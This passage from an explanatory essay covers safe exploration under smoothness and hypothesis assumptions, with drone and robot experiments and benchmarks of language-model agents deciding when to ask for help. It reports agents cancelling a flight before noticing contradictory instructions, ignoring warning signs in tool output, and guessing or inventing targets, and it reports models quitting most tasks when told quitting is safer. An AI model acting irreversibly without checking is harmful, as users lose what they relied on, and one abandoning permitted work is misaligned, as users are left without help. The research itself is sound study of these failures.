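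SafeOpt and LoSBO are more fragile because they use the assumed constant to decide what to try. In the drone example, the measured safety margin was 2 and L was 3, so LoSBO accepted settings up to about 0.57 away. If the engineer had wrongly assumed L was 0.3, LoSBO would have accepted settings up to 5.7 away, where the true margin could be as low as −15 and the next flight could destroy the drone.

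If the agent's hypotheses don't include the truth, it has no bound to adjust and may get no warning. A Bayesian agent can become more confident in a false model as data come in. An agent whose safe set is too large may see only normal measurements until it tries a fatal setting.

Random checks can expose some wrong assumptions. The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues asks its mentor questions at random throughout its run, and if no policy in its class fits all the mentor's answers, the class is wrong. But these checks can't reveal that L is too small.

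### Robots and process control

The smoothness assumption is easiest to defend for a machine with a few continuous settings, a known safe starting point and a danger that shows up in measurements before it does damage. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tested SafeOpt on such a machine, a small four-rotor drone, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*.

The algorithm tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone reacts to errors in its position and to its speed. It chose from 10,000 combinations, including some that were certain to cause a crash. In each experiment, the drone had to move one metre, and the algorithm scored its flight over five seconds. A combination counted as unsafe if its score fell below a threshold close to the initial controller's score. That controller flew poorly but stayed in the air.

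The algorithm first tried combinations close to the initial one, then explored more widely, and finally refined the best ones. None of its 30 experiments fell below the threshold, and the drone ended up with a fast, smooth response. An ordinary optimizer would have started with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a fixed band of two standard deviations, a width that often failed to contain the true function in Fiedler and colleagues' later simulations. Even if the 30 flights had been independent, they could not have ruled out a failure rate of about 9%.

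In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) study robots that don't always move as intended, such as a rover skidding on sand. Their method assumes a bound on the kernel norm, a safe starting region and known probabilities for where each action leads. In 80 simulated trials on a grid, the rover moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally, but it reached its goal every time without entering a dangerous area. An older method that ignored the randomness had a safety violation in 65% of trials.

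A second version handles continuous positions but no longer guarantees a safe way back. It violated safety in 6.8% of 425 simulated runs, against about 50% for the older method. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations and failed attempts mainly to poor settings for the Gaussian process. When they let the algorithm narrow its confidence band whenever it got stuck, the rover reached its goal in 88% of runs instead of 70%, but violations rose to 9.9%.

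They also had a robot arm push past containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance. A container doesn't tilt until the arm touches it, so tilt alone gives no early warning. They therefore added a penalty that rises as the arm gets closer, which made the measured danger change more gradually. They also described the arm's position relative to each container, so that earlier measurements remained useful after a container moved.

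In one set of 55 simulated trials, the arm tipped a container too far in two (3.6%). When the algorithm assumed more randomness, there were no violations, but the arm reached its goal less often. A real arm also succeeded in two arrangements of weighted crisp tubes. In cases like these, engineers can partly create the smoothness they need by choosing what to measure.

### A machine of a few known types

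Assuming that risk is smooth is much less useful when the main uncertainty is which of several distinct types a machine is. Suppose a maintenance robot has to open a valve that was sold in four versions that look the same. Two open clockwise and two open anticlockwise, and forcing a valve the wrong way breaks it. No valve is halfway between two versions, so measurements on one version don't gradually become less relevant to another.

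A list of hypotheses is credible here because it can come from the manufacturer's records. If the robot gives each of four versions a prior of 1/4 and keeps every version with a posterior above 0.25%, the chance that it ever drops the true one is at most 1%. If a technician knows the version and each answer rules out at least one possibility, three answers are enough to identify it. With noisy sensors, ten readings that are each twice as likely under the true version as under a false one reduce the false version's weight relative to the true one by a factor of about 1,000.

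Even the general bound for Kosoy's delegative agent becomes manageable. With four hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and at most a 1% chance of discarding the true hypothesis, the expected number of delegations over the robot's lifetime is at most about 11,000.

The remaining danger is a valve that isn't on the list, such as a counterfeit. To help detect one, the designers can add a rival model that gives some probability to many different readings. The robot should stop and ask if the rival ever gives the data at least 100 times the probability that each of the four versions does. If the valve is one of the four, the martingale bound limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, because the rival would have to beat the true version by that margin. But this check won't detect a counterfeit that behaves normally until someone turns it.

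### Agents that act through text and code

Both assumptions are hard to state in a checkable form for an agent that sends emails, edits files and runs code. A language model has no explicit list of worlds, so designers can't look up how much weight it gives the true one. To rely on smoothness, they would need a way to measure distance between commands so that nearby commands have similar risk, but one extra space can turn a routine command into a disaster.

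The mentor may not have a single fixed policy either. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer science students label 156 proposed actions by an AI agent, choosing whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79 of them.

Designers can still ask whether these agents recognize when they need help. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they should have acted, but only 59% when they should not have.

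The models abstained no more reliably when a task would change something than when it only required a report. Some cancelled a flight before detecting a contradiction in the instructions for rebooking it. Abstaining at that point is too late, because the user has already lost the original flight.

Some tasks contained a problem that the agent could discover only while using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent went ahead anyway. A better detector of unfamiliar situations would not have been enough, because the agent also has to stop when the detector finds one, and the theorems assume that it does.

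Coding agents have a similar weakness. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each task and let the agent ask a simulated person about them. With all the details and up to three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of database tasks and 69% of software engineering tasks. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39% and 9%. The test is strict because missing a single detail makes a task unsolvable, but agents could not find or guess the details without asking.

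Agents often guess instead of asking. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) grouped the cases in which GPT-5.4 should have held back on robot tasks but did not. In the largest group (964 cases), the model picked one of several plausible targets without asking. In another 430 cases, it invented a target.

Liu and colleagues found that models better at completing tasks were not meaningfully better at stopping when they should. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models optimized for reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than other models.

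Tests that only ask a model for its opinion can overstate its caution. Pochampally tested ten models, and all of them paused to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Rewording a question without changing its meaning shifted how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. This casts doubt on any guarantee that assumes similar inputs lead to similar outcomes when the model decides.

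Instructions and training can help. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

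This instruction is an informal version of pessimism, and some models followed it much more than others. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Helpfulness fell only a little, partly because most models scored about 1 out of 3 or less on it before the change.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and it also solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between databases and software engineering, which suggests the model learned something general about recognizing gaps. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested here.

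A more formal approach lets the agent estimate its own chance of success. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model updates this estimate as it works, using its own signals of uncertainty, and hands over to a stronger model when that has the higher expected value. The regret bound depends on *calibration*, meaning that tasks given a 90% chance of success should succeed about 90% of the time. It is still unclear whether current language models are calibrated well enough. A model that is calibrated on average could still be overconfident about the rare task that leads to catastrophe.

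Writing the rules down may be the most reliable option at present. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy, they followed it with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. This avoids both assumptions where a rule applies, but it protects only against dangers that someone foresaw and wrote a rule for.

### Combining the two assumptions

In the main algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, a class of possible mentor policies keeps the number of mistakes low, and local generalization limits how bad each one can be. A distance check can also protect an agent that has a list of hypotheses.

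The agent with 1,000 candidate thresholds settled on 0.371 when the mentor's true threshold was 0.3704. Suppose this agent acts alone only if it has seen the mentor take the same action within a distance of 0.0001 of the current situation. At 0.3708, its remaining candidate, 0.371, implies action 0, but the mentor has never taken action 0 within that distance. The agent therefore asks, and the mentor takes action 1. This rules out the last candidate, so the agent discovers that the true threshold was never on its list.

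The agent can then rely on distances alone. In a million random situations with L = 2, it makes at most about 100 mistakes, with a total added risk of about 1% instead of up to 30%, and asks for help about 7,500 times instead of 13. The distance check removes the danger of a silent failure, but it still depends on local generalization being true.

Another way to combine the assumptions is to use a prior restricted to smooth functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant and used only the confidence band, because their kernel already makes very steep functions unlikely. Designers then have one fewer number to tune, but they must still choose the kernel's length scale and variance. Berkenkamp and colleagues think designers can usually find cautious values, though the algorithm then needs more experiments.

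A smooth prior can also make a pessimistic agent less timid. With a very broad prior, the agent has to consider worlds where a reactor is safe at 399 degrees and explodes at 400, and no measurement below 400 degrees counts against them. The smooth prior gives these worlds almost no weight, so safe measurements at 399 degrees are evidence about 400. But if the real reactor does explode at 400, the same prior leads the agent to overlook the danger.

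Designers can also start from a rough physical model and model its errors with a Gaussian process. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest this to speed up learning but did not use it in their drone experiments. If a machine is one of a few known types, each hypothesis could combine the manufacturer's model of one type with a smooth correction for wear. No hypothesis would then have to describe the machine exactly, and the correction would have to be smooth only within each type. Still, no hypothesis would cover a crack that makes a worn part fail suddenly.
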